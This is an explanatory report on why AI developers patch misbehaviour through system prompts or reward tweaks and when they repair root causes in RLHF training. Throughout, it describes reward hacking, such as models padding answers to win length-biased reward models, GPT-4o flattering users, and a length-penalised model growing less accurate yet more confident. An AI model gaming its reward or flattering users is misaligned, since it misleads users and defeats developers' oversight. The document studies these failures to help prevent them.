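# Quick Fixes and Root-Cause Repairs in AI Alignment Training: What Developers' Incentives Favor

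## How models are trained after pretraining, and what counts as a patch

Alignment training aims to make a language model behave as its developer intends, for example by answering questions, keeping to the truth and refusing to help with crimes. When a model still misbehaves, the developer can suppress the behavior, perhaps by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions, or can find what caused it in training and change that. Suppression is usually quicker and cheaper. People disagree about whether AI companies' incentives push them to settle for it, and about how much harm follows if they do. Judging the evidence requires some knowledge of how developers train these models and where they can intervene.

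### From text predictor to product

In pretraining, the developer adjusts a neural network until it predicts each next word well across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and the weekday on which 2009 began.

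Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or agent. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on good answers written by people or by existing models and picks up the form of a helpful reply. Next the developer collects comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Thousands of these marks go into training a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. It gives each answer a single number r, and the usual recipe fits the numbers so that

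P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of two points means that A wins about 88% of the time.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from how it was before this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the result can supply the score instead of the reward model.

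Developers train commercial models on several scores at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and says that each of these signals has quirks. According to the same post, the checks before release include fixed test sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and finally a trial with a small number of users. The released model runs with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's message. Developers usually repeat this process, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they keep revising the preference data, the evaluation prompts and the reward models.

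### How an imperfect score goes wrong

Each of these scores is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how each falls short. Human comparisons reduce many considerations to one number. An AI judge introduces another model's blind spots. A unit test checks only the final result, not how the model reached it.

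A model can learn to write too much from a small bias in raters' choices. Suppose that raters choosing between two answers of equal quality pick the longer one slightly more often, perhaps because it looks more thorough. A reward model fitted to those choices scores longer answers higher. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, some longer than others by chance. The longer ones score higher, so the update makes answers like them more likely, and the average answer is longer in the next round. After enough rounds, the model pads all its answers.

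The model does not need to know what the raters got wrong. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that it only has to keep whatever scores high. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, though some authors use the term only when real quality falls as the score rises. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

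*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) documents the length example in a small Llama model trained with RLHF on three sets of preference data. On web question answering, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Comparing only answers of similar length left 2% of the gain in reward on that dataset, and 27% and 53% on the other two. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. Simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the fine-tuned starting point 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The raters were language models, which may also favor longer answers, so these figures probably overstate the improvement from both methods.

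The damage depends on how hard the developer optimizes and where the score's errors lie. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used one fixed reward model as the "true" judge and trained against another. True quality rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and then declined. A flawed score does not always cause such a decline. As Wahi points out, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them all correctly and does no damage. Errors matter when they favor something the model can easily produce more of, such as length.

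### Where a developer can step in

There are seven places to intervene against the padding, running roughly from cheapest to costliest.

The system prompt comes first because changing it can take one sentence and no training. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.7 verbose and, in April 2026, added a line to its coding tool's system prompt to shorten the model's output. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but one of a broader set of tests run after release showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it. The company had also worked on verbosity through training and product design.

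An output filter is a program that checks the finished answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. To limit length, the filter could return an overlong answer for shortening, or request several answers and show the shortest adequate one.

A developer can change the reward formula to subtract points as an answer gets longer, which takes a line of code and a new round of reinforcement learning. If a language model does the scoring, the developer can add to the judge prompt (its scoring instructions) that length earns no credit. AI judges are popular partly for their price. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that ranking answers this way costs a tenth of what human annotators cost. But *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4, used as a judge,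 also favors long answers, so the bias spreads wherever developers use such a judge.

At an earlier stage, the developer can change the training data, for instance by balancing the comparisons so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter. The developer must then train a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Balancing can also make the reward model less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the web question answering data, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to about −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On a set of synthetic dialogues, the same treatment barely changed the correlation.

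Training environments, the tasks with tools and automatic graders on which agents practice, take more engineering. An environment could grade a summary on whether a second model can use it to answer questions within a time limit, rather than on how it reads, so that padding would earn no reward. The most expensive option is better oversight by raters with more time, more expertise or AI help in checking claims, who can tell that the extra three paragraphs add nothing. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go further, drawing on system safety, the engineering study of accidents in complex systems. They argue that no technical change to the model alone can make it safe, and that the design has to include the people and institutions around it.

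### Telling a patch from a repair

A patch suppresses a symptom and leaves in place the condition that produces it. A root-cause repair changes the data, the training task, the reward source or the oversight so that the condition no longer exists. Three questions help to place a given change:

1. Does it touch the source of the wrong incentive?
2. Does the failure return if the developer removes the change?
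3. Does it hold for variants that nobody tested?

In the length example, the source of the problem is the raters' preference for long answers, which their comparisons record. A word limit in the system prompt doesn't change that preference. A length penalty mostly doesn't either, because the reward model still rewards padding and the penalty then offsets the reward. New comparisons from better-informed raters do address the source.

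Removal is the easiest test to picture, since deleting a word limit should bring the long answers back. In practice, developers tend to change the model and the prompt together, which makes the results hard to interpret. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that the next version lacked this instruction and presumed that the new model had lost the habit. By September the instruction was back, in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The habit was either hard to train out or reported too late, according to Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. The instruction about verbosity has lasted longer. Willison noticed it in the chat prompt for Opus 4.7 in April, and the November 9 version in Anthropic's *Prompt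 sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) still includes an instruction to keep responses focused and concise.

The question about untested variants is the hardest for a fix to satisfy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. With the penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither figure moved from the starting model's level when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that a model under pressure to be brief saves words by dropping hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and reward models already tend to score blunter answers higher.

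Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no benchmark built on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the benchmark's designers know the true quality of every answer. Telling them apart requires examining what the newly trained model writes and measuring traits the fix did not target. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success, though some of the methods may work well.

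The difference between a patch and a repair is one of degree, and the effort a fix takes is a poor guide to it. Work on the data can overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. Several recent models, whose makers had curated the data against verbosity, were now biased against length, and picked the correct answer over a wrong one less reliably when the correct one was long. A change of formula, by contrast, can work very well. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the length of answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A different way of combining length and reward held them at 1,178 and still raised the score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8.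 The reward model was presumably still biased toward length, but training no longer rewarded it, so this change falls somewhere between a patch and a repair.

A patch can also be the right first response when a fuller repair takes longer. After an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night. It began restoring the old model the next day, and that took about 24 hours.

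### Four explanations for a patch

A developer may ship a patch because its incentives favor one, because it doesn't know the cause of the problem, because it has no repair that works, or because it sensibly plans to patch first and repair later. These cases look much alike to outsiders.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a quirk that went unfixed at first because the company didn't know its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Months later, after GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had been scoring creature metaphors highly. It then removed the signal and filtered the training data, which addressed the cause with fairly little effort. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI patched that model with a line in its developer prompt instead.

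Sometimes developers know the cause of a problem but lack a remedy. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by subtracting a single direction from a reward model's internal activity, which took little labeled data and no retraining. The same method did not work for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth. Singhal and colleagues tried remedies for length bias at every stage from data to KL penalty, and none worked in all their settings.

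There is also some evidence that developers use quick fixes as a sensible first step before fixing the problem in training. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that Claude 4's prompt had dropped all the small corrective instructions in Claude 3.7's. The new model could still handle at least one of the old trick questions, counting the letter R in "strawberry", without them. Breunig inferred that Anthropic patches faults in the prompt first, then trains them out of the next model. This is an outsider's interpretation of two prompts, but it is consistent with the new model's performance on that question.

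The incentive explanation applies only when the developer knows the cause, has a repair that works and has had a training run in which to use it, yet keeps the patch because the repair would cost more than the developer stands to lose. Outsiders can seldom establish all of that. Breunig's two guesses about "honestly" are, in effect, that there was no repair or that the bug was reported late, and the prompt is consistent with both. The explanations also overlap. OpenAI traced its goblin problem by comparing training outputs with and without the creature words and checking how its reward signals scored each. A company that never pays for that kind of search will be sincerely unaware of the cause, and its patches will look the same as those of a company that searched and found nothing.

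## Economic and organizational theory: when a quick fix pays

Whether a company funds the search for a root cause depends partly on what it rewards its staff for doing. Economists and management researchers had identified reasons to expect companies to do too little of this work long before language models existed.

### Effort goes where the measurement is

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, tying a teacher's pay to students' test scores leads the teacher to drill the basic skills the tests cover, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

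In the two-task version, the employee receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The best bonus for the employer is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra hour on the measured task is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of other work worth $300 an hour. The employer loses $50 on net (100 − 150), so it does better with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a result about a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not care. If the job is worthless without care, and both draw on the same attention, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would drive care to zero. The proof assumes that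 people do some work willingly without a bonus.

In an AI company, launch dates, benchmark scores and open complaints are easy to count. Adding a line to the system prompt can close a complaint the same day. Better preference data may prevent complaints next year, but nobody can count the complaints it prevents. The theory therefore predicts too many patches wherever managers strongly reward what they can count. It also implies that an employer can reduce the problem by weakening the bonus, or by separating easily measured tasks from the rest so that a team without launch targets looks for causes. How far the theory applies to a given lab depends on how that lab sets pay and promotion, which outsiders rarely know.

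In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI training, treating the AI model as the employee and the reward model as the performance measure. They prove that if the score covers only some aspects of quality, the trained model puts less effort into the others than the developer would want. Tools make this worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and few evaluation budgets grow that fast. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is structural and not a correctable bug, which supports one rival explanation for patches, that no complete repair exists. But their proof shows only that some gap will always remain. A developer can still close a particular gap, such as the reward for padding, by measuring what the score left out.

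### How firefighting starves prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why so many companies fail at improvement programs that work well elsewhere. The title comes from an engineer at a car company.

In their model, output depends on hours worked and on capability, the amount of good output per hour. Capability builds slowly when staff spend time finding and removing the causes of defects, and it declines when they stop. If output falls short of a target, managers press for more work. Once staff have given up their breaks and evenings, the extra hours come out of maintenance and improvement. Output rises at once because capability hasn't yet fallen. Later capability falls, the shortfall comes back larger, and managers press again.

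Managers also tend to overestimate how much pressure helps. Repenning and Sterman imagine a team that needs six more productive hours a week from each person. Staff find two by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work that their managers don't see. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output, conclude that people had been slacking, and attribute all six hours to harder work, which is three times the real gain. The company then promotes people who rescued late projects, and those people favor others like themselves.

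Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, applied this thinking to a company that launches one product a year while doing the early work on the next. Problems in this year's product pull engineers away from next year's, which then reaches the design stage with more problems. In their simulation, a company that completes 60% of its planned early work one year manages about 75% the next and nearly all of it the year after. One that completes 40% manages about 25% the next year and eventually does none. A single year with 20% too much work did no lasting harm, but 25% tipped the company into permanent firefighting, and a smaller overload can do the same to a company that is normally busier.

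AI developers' product cycles also overlap. GPT-5.5, for example, had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. If the people who patch the current model are also the ones who would build better data and training environments for its successor, the same loop could develop. Neither article has evidence on whether staff time is the bottleneck at AI companies, and a real organization's tipping point is hard to locate.

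Repenning and Sterman describe a team at a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, that stopped the wasteful burning of butane in two weeks. The repair cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief among staff that they had no time or resources for improvement and could never make a difference. A company can therefore neglect a repair even when its financial incentives favor one.

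They also report that Du Pont plants that adopted a maintenance program cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. The adopting plants may have been better run to begin with. The gains took time. When the Lima refinery began a similar program, its maintenance costs rose by 30% over the first six months, which could have led an impatient manager to cancel it.

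### Patches as debt

A patch can make the later repair harder. Programmers call the extra work a shortcut creates later technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) draws on experience at Google to argue that machine learning is especially prone to it. Engineers can often change one part of ordinary software without affecting the rest, but a learned system mixes all its inputs together, so changing one input, setting or data source can alter the effect of every other.

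One example from Sculley and colleagues resembles a patch. An engineer has a model that solves one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and trains a small correction on top of the existing model. The correction depends on that model's faults, so improving the model can make the whole system worse. They call this an improvement deadlock.

A length penalty could produce a similar deadlock. Suppose a developer tunes the penalty to cancel a reward model's bias toward long answers, and a year later trains a new reward model without that bias. The old penalty now makes answers too short. The repair looks like a regression, and someone has to remember why the penalty was there. Sculley and colleagues say there are often sound reasons to take on debt, but they warn that hidden debt compounds silently.

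This kind of debt is easy to hide in prompts. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) uses "prompt debt" for prompts without owners, tests or documentation, including odd phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. Dingler traces the problem to the cost of testing. Rerunning tests of ordinary code is almost free, but every test of a prompt requires paid model calls. In an invented example, a suite of 500 cases, each run five times through a chain of four calls, would take 10,000 calls. Rewording the prompt and reading a few answers costs almost nothing. Companies test too little because they see the cost of testing but not the benefit.

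Researchers have measured only the technical debt that programmers admit to in code comments. *PromptDebt* (2025) found that prompt debt was the most common kind specific to language models. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) reports that these comments lasted a median of 553 days in software built on language models, compared with 401 in other machine learning projects and 776 in software without machine learning. Developers removed roughly half of the comments overall, but under 5% of the debt that was there from the start. These figures don't show that language models make debt unusually persistent. They also describe only code, and developers' changes to rewards and training data may follow a quite different pattern.

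### A simple decision model

So far the trouble has come from staff and managers who neglect work that would benefit their company. But a patch may also be the company's best choice. Let c be the cost of making a patch, n the number of times the developer expects to have to make one, and H the residual harm, meaning the losses that continue with the patch in place. Let R be the cost of the repair and D the value lost to delay while the developer carries it out. A developer that counts only its own money will patch when

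n × c + H < R + D

In an example with invented figures, a developer's model pads its answers. Each patch costs $30,000 in staff time and testing, and the problem needs a new one every three months. Annoyed customers cost the developer another $50,000 a quarter, so a year of patching costs 4 × ($30,000 + $50,000), or $320,000. New comparisons and retraining cost $250,000 and delay a launch by two weeks at $75,000 a week, for a total of $400,000. Patching saves the developer $80,000 over the year.

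| Invented scenario | Cost of patching | Cost of repair | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, on sale for a year | $320,000 | $400,000 | Patch |
| One model, replaced after three months | $80,000 | $400,000 | Patch |
| Repair keeps working in later models, for three years in all | $960,000 | $400,000 | Repair |
| One model for a year, with a rival about to launch, so that delay costs four times as much | $320,000 | $850,000 | Patch |
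| The same, but unhappy customers switch to the rival, so that residual harm also quadruples | $920,000 | $850,000 | Repair |
| One model for a year, counting another $400,000 of harm to outsiders | $720,000 | $400,000 | Repair |

A short model lifetime favors the patch only if the repair can't be carried over to the next model. In this example, patching costs $80,000 a quarter, so a repair that carries over pays for itself after five quarters, however many models the company releases in that time. Developers can reuse better comparisons or a better grader across successive models, though not forever, because data goes out of date. A product team responsible only for the current model will find that the repair costs more than it saves, even though it may save the company money overall.

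Competition can push either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, which raises D. *Sell First, Fix Later* shows a similar pull toward early release in ordinary software. Because sending a fix to one more user costs almost nothing, a vendor in a larger market has reason to release a buggier product earlier and fix it later. In an earlier version of the same paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) find that under competition the firm with the more valuable product releases earlier, with more bugs, but also invests more in fixing them. Earlier release can be good for society, since a monopolist in their model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best. They count any fix after release as a "patch", however thorough, so their results justify late fixes but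 not superficial ones.

Competition also raises H by letting customers leave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors can take business from its rivals, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The provider's safety training benefits every agency, but the fees it negotiates capture only part of the gain, so it may spend too little. The agencies might then each pay to correct the same fault in their own chatbots while its source stays in the shared model. The analysis covers routine errors, not catastrophes, and Tsoy derives the results from assumptions about costs and bargaining without testing them on market data.

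A little evidence suggests that users push developers to clean up. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) looked at seven open-source deep learning frameworks, which programmers use to build neural networks. Their developers removed admitted technical debt faster than earlier studies had found in traditional applications. The researchers suggest that a large user base may add pressure, but they didn't test this.

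Harm to outsiders is the clearest reason to expect companies to patch too often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. In the last row of the table, the company still saves $80,000 by patching, but society as a whole loses $320,000. The loss may be larger, because part of what the company counts as the cost of delay is revenue that goes to a rival instead. But waiting also hurts users who would have benefited from an earlier launch, and the company doesn't count all of that loss either.

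The calculations above assume the developer knows what to repair. Repenning and Sterman, who strongly favor root-cause repairs, acknowledge that finding the cause takes time and sometimes fails. Suppose the padding has one of two equally likely causes, and a successful repair would last three years. A developer that repairs at once spends $400,000, and half the time has to spend it again on the other cause, for an average of $600,000. It could instead patch for one quarter at $80,000, spend $50,000 on finding the cause, and then spend $400,000 on the right repair, for a total of $530,000. Even a developer committed to the repair would therefore save an average of $70,000 by patching first.

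A developer can also misjudge the terms. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the length penalty made a small model less accurate and more confident, and a developer who checked only length would have missed this addition to the residual harm. A developer can also overlook technical debt, since each patch may raise the cost of the eventual repair. Both errors make patches look better than they are, whereas overestimating how long a repair will last makes the repair look better than it is.

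### Predictions that separate the explanations

If incentives explain why developers choose patches, a patch should persist even after the developer knows the cause of the failure, can afford a repair and has completed a training run that could have included it. A developer that patched because it didn't know the cause should start a repair soon after the diagnosis, and one that meant to patch first and repair later should make the repair in its next model. Patches will also persist if no repair exists, but then even the developers that lose most from the failure should still rely on them, and those developers should drop them soon after someone finds a method that works.

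Developers are also likely to prioritize root-cause repairs where failures lose them revenue. A coding agent's errors drive away paying customers, so a developer would probably fix the training behind them sooner than it would fix a similarly difficult fault that mostly harms people who aren't its customers. But paying customers also send detailed bug reports, so the developer may repair those faults first simply because it understands them sooner. The fairest test would compare faults whose causes the developer already knows.

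A sudden change in the stakes can be more informative. Suppose a developer has relied on a patch for a year, a scandal breaks, and a repair follows within weeks using methods that everyone already had. The developer could probably have made the repair earlier but had less to lose by leaving it undone. If the scandal produces only another patch, the evidence that incentives delayed the repair is weaker, though a repair may take longer than public attention lasts.

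The butane at Lima complicates this account. A company may keep a patch after diagnosing the underlying fault because its staff are overloaded, not because it has calculated that patching pays. The two causes should produce different patterns of repair. A company that calculates will repair the faults that cost it money. A company caught in firefighting will put off even profitable repairs, and it should make fewer of them after rushed launches and more when staff have time to spare.

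## Technical reports: length penalties, reward clipping and their alternatives

Padding is useful for testing these predictions because, since 2020, researchers have been publishing changes to the reward formula that affect length. Padding also costs the developer money, since every extra word takes computing time and a company that sells flat-rate subscriptions can't pass that cost on directly. If companies neglect root causes mainly when somebody else bears the harm, they should address padding more carefully than most faults.

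### The KL penalty, 2020 to 2023

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first large RLHF projects, which trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. To guard against length bias in the data, the researchers kept only posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They also worked closely with their raters, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

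The reward model was biased toward long summaries even though the raters were careful. Raters made small edits that improved a summary, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. The larger model did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% for which a separate group of people preferred the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, while the people's fell only to 76.4%. The trained system in turn wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of its lead over a system that had only learned from examples.

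Stiennon and colleagues' reward formula included a KL penalty:

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm is about 10, and with β at 0.04 the answer loses 0.4 points. Ratios that large can arise easily because a whole answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

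Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the model trying varied answers and stops it from writing text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. The penalty does not fix the reward model's weakness on unfamiliar text. When the researchers relaxed the penalty and optimized harder against an early reward model, people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, until higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries. Improving the reward model would have been slow, since the human comparisons used to train it had already taken thousands of hours to collect, and doubling their number raised its accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

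*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 general instruction-following model, kept the same penalty. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) also rescaled its rewards, which usually means subtracting the average of recent scores and dividing by their spread. This preserves the ranking of answers, but the division changes how much the score counts against the KL penalty. If scores typically vary by five points, dividing by five makes a fixed KL penalty weigh five times as much relative to the score. Singhal and colleagues describe Meta's changes as ad hoc adjustments that made training more stable.

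### What a length penalty does to the scores

Singhal and colleagues found that RLHF makes answers longer chiefly because of the reward model. Many researchers had noticed the effect by 2023, but most had dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. In the study's data, raters chose the longer of two web answers 55.7% of the time, and the reward model amplified this small bias. It learned little from most comparisons and a lot from a few easy ones in which the longer answer usually won. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. A repair may therefore have to change both the comparisons and how reward models learn from them.

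Among the remedies Singhal and colleagues tried was this penalty:

r′ = r + (1 − length/N) × σ

N is a length that the developer doesn't want answers to exceed, and σ is a running average of how widely the scores in a batch vary, which keeps the penalty in proportion to the scores. If N = 400 and σ = 1, a 200-token answer that scores 2.0 gains half a point and ends at 2.5, while a 400-token answer that scores 2.4 stays at 2.4. The original scores imply that raters would choose the longer answer about 60% of the time, yet training now favors the shorter one.

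Whether that is an improvement depends on why the longer answer was ahead. With these settings, the penalty subtracts 0.25 points for every extra 100 tokens. If the reward model overrates longer answers by exactly that much, the penalty cancels the bias, and the shorter answer was better by 0.1 points. But if the reward model overrates them by only 0.1 points per 100 tokens, just half of the longer answer's 0.4-point lead was spurious, and the penalty has reversed a correct ranking. The developer can't tell from the formula which case applies, so they have to measure the bias or adjust N until the answers look about right. The strength of the penalty also drifts during training because σ changes.

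The table gives the average length in tokens after several of the changes that Singhal and colleagues tested. The percentages show how often simulated raters preferred the result to ordinary RLHF. A dash means no reported result. The length penalty has a dash because the reward failed to rise during training.

| Change | Web questions | Technical questions | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
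| None (starting model) | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary RLHF | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Comparisons balanced by length | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |

The length penalty worked on one dataset out of three, and stricter versions made training more likely to fail. On web questions, rescaling removed most of the extra length with almost no loss in preference. The best result in the table came from balancing the comparisons in the data. On technical questions, this produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated raters preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF. But on the dialogues, balancing did no better than the length penalty. A developer reading these results in 2023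 could reasonably have concluded that no dependable repair existed. If the simulated raters favored long answers, the methods that shortened answers were somewhat better than they look.

### Caps and squashed rewards

A developer can also limit rewards with a hard cap, which lowers every score above a set level to that level. Suppose an honest answer scores 2.5, a padded one 4 and a heavily padded one 7. With a cap of 5, they score 2.5, 4 and 5. The heavily padded answer now scores less, but the padded answer still beats the honest one by as much as before, because the cap doesn't change scores below it. With a cap of 3, the two padded answers tie, still ahead of the honest one. Only a cap at or below 2.5 removes the advantage of padding, but it would also stop the model from learning what distinguishes a good answer from an excellent one.

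A smoother version passes the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens toward 0 at one end and 1 at the other:

r′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The developer first centers the score by subtracting r_ref, the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. If the honest answer is the reference, it gets 0.50, the padded answer 0.82 and the heavily padded one 0.99. The first 1.5 points of undeserved score add 0.32 to the reward, and the next 3 points add only 0.17. But the curve never stops rising, so the answers stay in the order the reward model gave them. Squashing slows the exploit most when the undeserved scores are very high, but padding often starts with modest ones.

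The training algorithm can undo part of this protection. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Once every answer in a group is heavily padded, their rewards all fall on the flat part of the curve and differ by perhaps a hundredth of a point. Dividing by the equally tiny standard deviation makes those differences large again.

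In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues passed their reward model's scores through a centered sigmoid to stabilize the training of Qwen3-8B. With the sigmoid alone, ordinary GRPO still doubled the average length of answers.

### Correcting the bias more precisely

A fixed length penalty treats the bias as growing by the same amount with every token. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how the bias varies with length. Their method, FiMi-RM, trains a small second network to predict an ordinary reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then much more slowly, and in some cases fell slightly. A straight-line penalty fitted to such a curve corrects too little among short answers and too much among long ones.

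FiMi-RM then retrains the reward model to keep predicting people's choices while making its scores as unrelated as possible to the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the measured curve stays accurate as the reward model changes. This method changes the reward model itself and requires no new comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. One is ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality, assuming that the length bias is linear. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model agreed with human raters. The last two describe a language model trained on 8,000 pairs of answers labeled by that reward model. The win rate is against the starting model, corrected for the automated judge's bias toward longer answers.

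| Reward model | Agreement when raters chose the longer answer | Agreement when raters chose the shorter | Length after training (tokens) | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fixed penalty shortened answers a little and lowered the corrected win rate, while FiMi-RM shortened them far more and raised the win rate. FiMi-RM's overall agreement with raters slipped from 70.1% to 69.8%, because raters in this dataset prefer the longer answer more often, and a length-biased model gets those cases right for the wrong reason. A developer that tracked only overall agreement would therefore have rejected the better reward model. The tests didn't include full reinforcement learning, which gives the model being trained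 more opportunity to exploit the reward model's remaining errors. Zhao and colleagues also question whether a reward model should ignore length entirely, since people often like detail and sometimes ask for it.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* leaves the reward model alone and changes how length enters the formula. Most penalties are additive: they give or take points for length whatever the answer's quality. That opens a shortcut. On a question the model can't answer, it can still raise its reward by giving up quickly. The new method, GR3, multiplies instead:

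r′ = r × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average is over the answers to the same prompt, so when a hard question needs long answers, they can be longer for the same penalty. Li and colleagues set α to 0.33. At that value, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that length keeps 86%, and an answer twice that length keeps 60%. An answer that earned no reward still gets none, however short it is.

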